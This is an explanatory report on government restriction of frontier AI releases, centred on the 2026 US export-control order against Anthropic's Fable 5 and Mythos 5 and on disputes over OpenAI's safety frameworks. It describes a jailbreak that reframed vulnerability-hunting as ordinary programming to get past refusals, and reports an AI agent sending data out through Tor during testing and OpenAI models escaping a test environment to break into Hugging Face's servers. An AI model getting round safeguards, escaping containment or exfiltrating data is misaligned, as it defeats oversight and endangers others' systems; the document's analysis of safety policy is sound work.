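# When a government is justified in restricting a frontier AI model's release over inadequate safety care

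## Frontier models, safety testing and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, summarise a contract and help plan a laboratory experiment, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the few companies that build frontier models. A developer releases a model when it makes the model available outside the company, whether to selected customers, to the public through a hosted service, or as files anyone can download. A restriction is any government act that delays, limits, suspends, forbids or sets conditions on a release.

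The question usually arises when a developer wants to release a frontier model, or has just released one, and somebody alleges that it did too little beforehand to find and reduce the model's dangers. The allegation may come from a rival company, an official who tested the model, an independent researcher or a member of the developer's own staff. A government must then decide whether to step in. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. Two weeks later, before GPT-5.6 came out, it asked OpenAI to stagger the model's release, with approval of access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

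### The dangers at issue

Under its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of three kinds of harm before deploying a model: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and loss of control over the model. Other developers use similar lists.

One worry is that a model could give would-be attackers the expertise they lack to make weapons, especially biological ones. In its *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model underlying both as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. It judges that the model cannot yet replace the rare specialists a team would need to make a novel one, but calls this judgement "much less clear" than for its earlier models.

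Loss of control means that a model acts in ways its developer and users did not intend and cannot readily stop. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, encountered a case during its own work. AISI reports that on July 28 its security monitoring detected data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and that staff traced the problem to one run of the AI agent they were evaluating. Staff had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off the developer's filters, so the episode is weak evidence of how the public version would behave.

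Cyber capability became the pressing danger in 2026 because it grew faster than the people measuring it had projected. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. AISI then found that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend.

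### From training to release

No agreed standard sets out what a developer must do before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of risk management and finds a lack of stable scientific consensus, along with emerging safety practices that sometimes conflict with those of older industries. Still, the large developers follow roughly the same process, which Anthropic has documented in detail for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

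A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data. It then trains the model further to behave as a useful assistant, saving copies, or snapshots, along the way. Testers often run capability tests on these snapshots with safeguards off, to measure what the model could do for someone who had got past its protections. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a collection of crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser, and told it to build a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to run an attacker's code. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts, or 88.4%, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's most capable generally available model. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so the absolute figure is a poor guide to attacks on real users. The comparison between the two models is much more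 reliable, because both were tested under identical conditions.

Nobody can run the equivalent experiment for weapons, so developers study people instead. Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and outside experts graded their plans. It reports significant "uplift", the extra help a model gives beyond what people can get elsewhere. The sample of ten was small, and the participants only wrote plans. The trial also used an earlier snapshot of the model with its harmlessness safeguards removed. Anthropic did not compare that snapshot directly with the finished model, though it expects the two to have broadly similar capabilities in the areas that matter for risk. Such details matter if someone later alleges carelessness, because a test of one version is evidence about another only to the extent that the two are alike.

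Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some are part of the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and others operate outside it. To catch dangerous cyber requests to Fable 5, a small detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI system, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 and the user is notified. The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Such filters also affect legitimate users. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dianne Penn as saying the company was "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Anthropic said the new safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions.

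Developers then red-team their work, which means having people or machines try to make a model or its safeguards fail. The attackers usually look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks vary widely in seriousness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor ones, which unlock only requests that the filters block out of caution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Before launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's filters for rewards and found no universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Anthropic concedes that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can notice them before anyone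 uses them at scale. The news site DIGIT noted that every system in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was open to some form of bypass. The existence of a jailbreak is therefore not enough to distinguish a careless developer from a careful one.

Some testing happens outside the company. In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements, so every major US developer was taking part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI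 Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

AISI plays a similar role in Britain. It tested early snapshots of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks. The model took over a company network from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts but failed to complete an attack on an industrial control system. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks if it already had access to them. This conclusion is more useful to an official than a benchmark score because it identifies which networks are at risk and under what condition.

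All of this testing is voluntary, and it depends on politics as well as the developers' goodwill. The Trump administration at one point asked American companies not to share new models with AISI before release, but had dropped the request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The US government finalised its own voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

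Many developers also let their own staff use a model before customers do, which can reveal problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, accordingly treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release.

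The developer then decides whether to release the model. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings and an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final judgment about risk. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" capability level, and during development as well for one at the "Critical" level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for cyber capability for the first time.

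These internal checks do sometimes stop a release. OpenAI decided that month not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company made this choice itself, so it falls outside the definition of a restriction, but it is relevant to how far a government can trust developers' judgement.

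The last step before or at release is publishing a safety report, often called a "system card". Anthropic published one of more than 300 pages on June 9, 2026, the same day it released the models. When the report comes out this late, outsiders without early access first see the evidence when customers get the model, so their allegations of inadequate care will tend to come after release.

### Hosted models and published weights

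How much that delay matters depends on the form of release. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can change the product at any time. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic changed how the model handled requests for help with building frontier language models. When the June order arrived, the company switched both models off for all users, trained an additional filter, and restored service by July 1.

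A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control. Anyone can copy them, run the model privately without the filters, and retrain it to remove its refusals. A developer can recall a hosted model, meaning withdraw it after release, but cannot recall files that people have downloaded. CAISI does evaluate models with published weights, and those NIST lists include DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. A bad result can warn the people who defend computer networks, but it cannot lead to a recall.

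A government worried about a hosted model can, within limits, wait for better evidence, because it can still have the model switched off after release. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the government has to act before publication or not at all. Waiting is risky even with a hosted model, since switching it off does not undo an attack it has already helped with or erase an exploit that a user has saved.

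Models with published weights can also limit how long a restriction on a hosted model keeps its abilities from the public. On narrow cyber tasks, AISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models had trailed the frontier by six to ten months. If that pattern held, keeping a hosted model from the public would give defenders some months before similar abilities became freely downloadable. AISI cautioned that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

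In a staged release, a developer opens a model to a small approved group first and to others later. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that defend important software. By September, according to the company, it was still reserving a less guarded version, Mythos 5.1, for vetted users while offering Fable 5.1 to the public. Limiting access reduces the number of people who might misuse a model but does less to prevent theft. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. The risk of theft exists whether or not the company has released a model.

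### Power, wisdom and lawfulness

Disputes about restriction often confuse three questions: whether governments should have the power to restrict releases, whether a particular use of that power is wise, and whether that use is lawful. A person can consistently say yes to one and no to another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to be able to block dangerous AI systems, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic also maintains that the jailbreak behind the June order exposed only routine defensive work. If that is right, it counts against the order but does little to change the case for giving governments the power.

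Whether a government should have the power to restrict a model's release depends on how officials are likely to use it over many cases, including ones where they are mistaken or under political pressure. Judging a particular restriction requires evidence about that case: how dangerous the model is, how good the evidence was at the time, and what a milder measure would have done. Whether the restriction is lawful depends on what the statutes permit and whether officials followed the required procedure, so its lawfulness doesn't show whether it was sensible.

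A government request can have much the same effect as an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported that Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company may in principle decline such a request, but a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may find this hard. If it complies, its customers face the same delay as under an order, and a court has much less to review.

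## The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the June 2026 order was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Officials and Anthropic agree on most of the sequence of events. They disagree about what they told each other in private calls on June 12 and about the danger of the flaw that prompted those calls. Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the dispute who spoke to reporters anonymously.

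### Before the release

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), relations improved somewhat in April, when Anthropic worked with US security agencies on the limited release of Mythos Preview.

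Wider access to Mythos then caused further problems. Citing The Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* reports the White House's claim that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the Fable dispute, over access by a foreign entity tied to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked the access without any such threat.

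On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary scheme for developers to share their most capable models with the government before release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the order. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on June 9.

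### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. In the days after the release, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and found a way to get the model to help with security flaws when it was supposed to refuse. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

By their account, the government learned of the finding on Thursday, June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call arranged for another purpose. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

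Other reports suggest the warning was less accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night specifically to share its report, and that at least five other companies contacted the administration that evening and the next morning. According to Nolan, Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. The difference matters because an investor that volunteers damaging evidence against its own interest is more persuasive than one answering officials who were already worried.

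On Friday, June 12, the warning led to a series of White House meetings involving the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. Early that afternoon, officials called Anthropic and told it to take both models down within 90 minutes. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives the time of the call as 1:15 p.m. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

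Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered green card holders and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Officials had asked for that earlier in the day, so it should not have surprised them. The shutdown also affected parts of the government. Defense One (2026) reported that some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and helps protect government networks, learned they would lose access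 to Mythos.

Reporters who saw the letter described its reasons differently. Bloomberg, in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that the letter did not state why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The two descriptions are compatible if Lutnick named a broad danger but gave no evidence that this release had increased it. Anthropic also complained that the letter lacked specific details.

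### The government's account

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's AI "czar", gave the fullest public statement of the government's case the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused, saying the jailbreak wasn't serious. The administration then "reluctantly" imposed the controls, Sacks said, and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

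Sacks thought the refusal was inconsistent with the company's reputation for caution. He argued that Anthropic had pressed for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes his charge that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Sacks also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. He based his post on conversations with people inside and outside government and presented it as what he believed to be true, so his account of the calls is second-hand.

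An unnamed official also told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and distributed the model anyway. This is true, but it would be true of any other frontier developer. It counts against Anthropic only if the company released a model whose safety depended on safeguards it should have known were too weak, or failed to act once someone showed it a serious vulnerability.

Officials also said that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order, but they did not tell Axios which step the company had skipped. The order was a week old when Fable 5 came out, and agencies had until August to set up the formal testing process it called for. That process did not yet exist, so Anthropic could not have broken its rules, though it could have fallen short of what officials had asked of it privately.

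The more damaging allegation is that Anthropic did not take the Amazon report seriously enough. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that if it had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". A senior official spoke of "recklessness" to Fox Business, and a source familiar with the calls told the outlet that Anthropic had brushed off the government's initial concerns. Senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to work with them. According to the same reporting, summarised by Nolan, Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

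Albergotti reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group, how it got in, or how the White House learned of it. Anthropic's spokesperson said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If the suspicion did influence the decision, the company had no opportunity to answer it.

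The NSA's role is also unclear. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the agency had been urging emergency export controls before the Fable launch, after the growing list of Mythos users damaged its trust in Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told The New York Times that NSA officials were not involved in Friday's decision. Both reports can be right if the agency argued for controls earlier but others made the decision on Friday. The agency's own experience with Mythos may partly explain its alarm. According to Tom's Hardware, Mythos reportedly broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within a few hours in an authorised NSA test, though it was working with other tools in highly specific simulated conditions. That result would be a reason to guard Mythos closely, but it is not evidence about the quality of Fable's safeguards.

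In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, defended the order before a House committee. Asked about Jassy's reported warning, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review, which he said the law did not require for this kind of letter.

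Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with a New York Times report that the Commerce Department had reviewed and tested Fable without finding significant concerns. Officials may have carried out a new evaluation between Thursday evening and Friday afternoon, or Kessler may have meant an assessment of what the underlying model could do without any safeguards, but he did not specify.

### Anthropic's account

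Anthropic responded on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said that in the weeks before launch it had worked with the US government, AISI, several private organisations and its own teams to red-team Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the June 9 release and the government had not objected.

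The company had never claimed that its safeguards would stop every jailbreak. It considered the Amazon finding the kind of minor failure the design allowed for, and said that government recalls over such failures would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

Anthropic said the only evidence the government had offered was a verbal description of a possible narrow jailbreak. The company had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak.

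Anthropic disclosed on June 30 that Fable 5 had, in one case, also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. This goes beyond pointing out flaws and makes the officials' alarm easier to understand. But Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as well as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also said that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

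These comparisons are the company's best evidence because they bear directly on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. If a cheaper model with fewer safeguards finds the same flaws, an attacker gains nothing by tricking Fable 5 into finding them. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its post gives no success rates, so a reader can't tell whether the weaker models succeeded every time or once in many attempts. However, several of the officials involved told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also had the capabilities it highlighted. Their account is more convincing than the company's own, since they had no obvious reason to help Anthropic.

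### An outside reading of the report

Anthropic also gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security, helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, and sits on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Moussouris, contains the clearest public description of what Amazon did. The researchers gave several models open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when asked directly to look for security problems, but it did much of the same work when the researchers presented the task as ordinary programming. They then turned its output into test scripts through a series of manual steps.

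Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and a model that can't help with this is of little use to them. She added that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. TechSpot reported that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, also reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though Moussouris said her colleagues had not yet read the report when they began signing.

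Her reading deserves weight because it is specific about the method, but she was not neutral. Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. The administration distrusted her because, according to Axios, it viewed her as a "radical Democrat", but that has no bearing on whether she described the report correctly.

She also told the Washington Examiner that Amazon's researchers had obtained output that someone could use to find vulnerabilities and generate test scripts. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker may be able to learn from the fix where an unpatched system is weak. This is why Anthropic had blocked some defensive requests. It classed Amazon's finding as a minor jailbreak.

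Her description also exposes a gap in the comparison tests. Known and planted flaws let researchers check the answers, but they are much less useful for finding out how far a technique can go, since the weaker models may have succeeded simply because the flaws were easy. The model underlying Fable 5 is far better at this work than the others in the comparison. The seriousness of the jailbreak depends on whether the same approach would have drawn out that extra ability on difficult, unfamiliar code.

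Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities. Fox Business, relaying the officials' view, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. It gave no supporting technical detail, and the two outside experts known to have read Amazon's research both agreed with Anthropic. On the public evidence, Anthropic's description is more likely to be correct. Officials may have had unpublished evidence from the other five companies that would change this assessment.

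### Where the accounts conflict

The two sides disagree about how much time Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with the company for hours early on Friday, trying to get it to pull the model. Anthropic's sources said the first contact came at about 1 p.m., when the company received its 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. The official may have been including conversations from later that afternoon, since the letter came more than two and a half hours after the deadline expired around 2:45 p.m. That would explain only part of the difference, because the official placed the talks early in the day.

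The two sides also disagree about whether officials could reach Amodei. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Sacks said Amodei would neither fix the jailbreak nor withdraw the model. Anthropic's sources said that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained only a demand to take the model down. But Anthropic clearly did not withdraw the models when officials first asked, and it told them the finding was minor. An official who thought the danger urgent could fairly hear that as a refusal, though a company that had just received a demand without reasons could just as fairly regard its questions and objections as discussion. The charge that Anthropic refused to withdraw the models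 is therefore well supported, but the charge that it refused to fix the flaw is much weaker.

Anthropic's complaint about missing details is slightly weaker if Amazon promptly told the company about the jailbreak, as Herrera and Nolan report, because Anthropic may then have known what the problem was before the government called. But it would still have had to guess that this was the "national security threat" officials meant, and the reports do not establish exactly when Anthropic received Amazon's findings.

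Sources close to Anthropic give different accounts of whether the government approved the release beforehand. One told Axios only that the government did not object. Another told Reuters, in the report carried by the Miami Herald, that the company had received the government's approval to deploy Fable 5, and Anthropic claimed "explicit approval", according to Axios. The difference matters because an agency that approves a release takes some responsibility for it, while an agency that stays silent may have had no procedure for objecting. The executive order gave the government no formal role in approving releases, so any approval must have been informal. Such approval would strengthen Anthropic's claim to have acted carefully, though new evidence could still justify the government in changing its mind three days later.

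Critics also doubted the government's motive. According to CyberScoop, Democratic Senator Mark Warner said the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised questions about whether objective security concerns were behind the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave that suspicion some support when he responded to the shutdown by celebrating the Pentagon's earlier break with the company. But the government soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well, which is hard to explain as a grudge against Anthropic. An administration official had also told Axios that the government was treating Mythos-level capability as the threshold for concern. Bad motives would make the government's unpublished evidence harder to trust, but they would not show that the danger was imaginary.

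### How the order ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by that Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. The government's demands were not entirely clear. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts say is impossible with current methods. A US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could resolve the stand-off, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The eventual settlement was much closer to what this official described.

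The government first eased the restrictions on June 26, but only for Mythos 5, the less guarded of the two models. Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Easing restrictions on the less guarded model first makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could use the models, since a short list of known organisations is easier to supervise than the public. The next day, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that other agencies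 had judged Fable 5 safe to return but that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree.

Meanwhile Anthropic trained its additional filter, or classifier, to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the few that get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure covers only the reported technique, not jailbreaks in general. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often.

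The fix bears Moussouris out only in part. Anthropic blocked the behaviour almost completely, which she had said could not meaningfully be done, but only by refusing more of the legitimate work she wanted to protect. After Fable's return, she criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Their opinion of the old safeguards matters most for judging the order, because if the government's own testers thought them strong, that counts heavily against the charge that Anthropic released Fable 5 without adequate protection. But the public knows of this opinion only through Anthropic, the company under investigation, and has not seen CAISI's methods or results. Safeguards can also be very strong by industry standards and still not be strong enough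 for a particularly dangerous model.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. He said his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach foreign users the controls were meant to exclude. The wording suggests that something had changed since June 12, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The new classifier is the obvious candidate. If it was decisive, the government accepted a fix for one narrow bypass as sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bypass had opened up the model's full cyber abilities.

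The withdrawal came with conditions. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick wrote in the June 30 letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to inform it of any malicious activity. DW, also drawing on Reuters, reports that Anthropic promised to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The terms go beyond the flaw in dispute and cover models Anthropic had not yet built.

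Anthropic announced further commitments, including earlier government access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and a shared scale with other companies for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Fortune (2026) described this as a return to the position before the government stepped in, which was broadly true for the public but not yet true for Mythos 5. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 access for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to restore it for its other partners in the US and abroad.

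## What counts as inadequate safety care

People who accuse a developer of inadequate safety care may mean any of four things, and proving one does not prove the others. The developer may have broken a legal rule. It may have broken a promise in its own safety framework, the document describing how it will find and control its models' dangers. It may have done less than a reasonable developer would have done in its place. Or its safeguards may have failed, however hard it tried.

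To show that a developer broke a rule, an accuser needs evidence of what the developer did and a rule that covered it, but does not need to show that the model is harmful. A developer can also obey the law and still take too little care, because rules leave gaps. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. California's frontier AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

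To prove a broken promise, the accuser has to compare the text of the framework with what the developer did, and the argument is usually about the text. To prove a lack of reasonable care, the accuser has to name a precaution the developer skipped and show that it was available at the time and worth its cost. This is the hardest of the four to prove. It is also the closest to what people ordinarily mean by carelessness, because it involves comparing the developer's effort with the danger it faced.

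A failed safeguard is the easiest shortcoming to show, since one working demonstration is enough. But jailbreaks are so common that a failure alone is little evidence of how much effort the developer made. Officials who accused Anthropic of recklessness over Fable 5 were alleging a lack of reasonable care, which goes beyond a failed safeguard.

### Broken promises

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes some broken promises illegal. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of violating this requirement with several releases.

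The Midas Project's first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's framework called for special safeguards at this level to prevent a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

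OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law and that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts, but it has also said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

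OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties differently. It could not rule out that the model had dangerous cyber capability, so it assumed the model did. It also could not measure the model's autonomy reliably, but it accepted indirect evidence that the model fell below the threshold. It is reasonable to criticize OpenAI's caution for this inconsistency. Whether OpenAI also broke a promise depends on what its framework meant, which it clarified only in the safety report released with the model. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

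The Midas Project made further accusations in September, which Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, defines three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it called the foundation of its approach.

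The newer framework supports only part of the complaint. OpenAI committed to using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, so it did not plainly promise to publish a tier for every model. But it did say that it would publish details of its risk assessments when a model launches, and that it currently assesses loss of control. The Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, although it does cover AI self-improvement, which OpenAI lists as one way control could be lost. The lack of a fuller account is therefore better evidence of a breach than the missing tiers. It is also more troubling, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after disclosing the Hugging Face attack.

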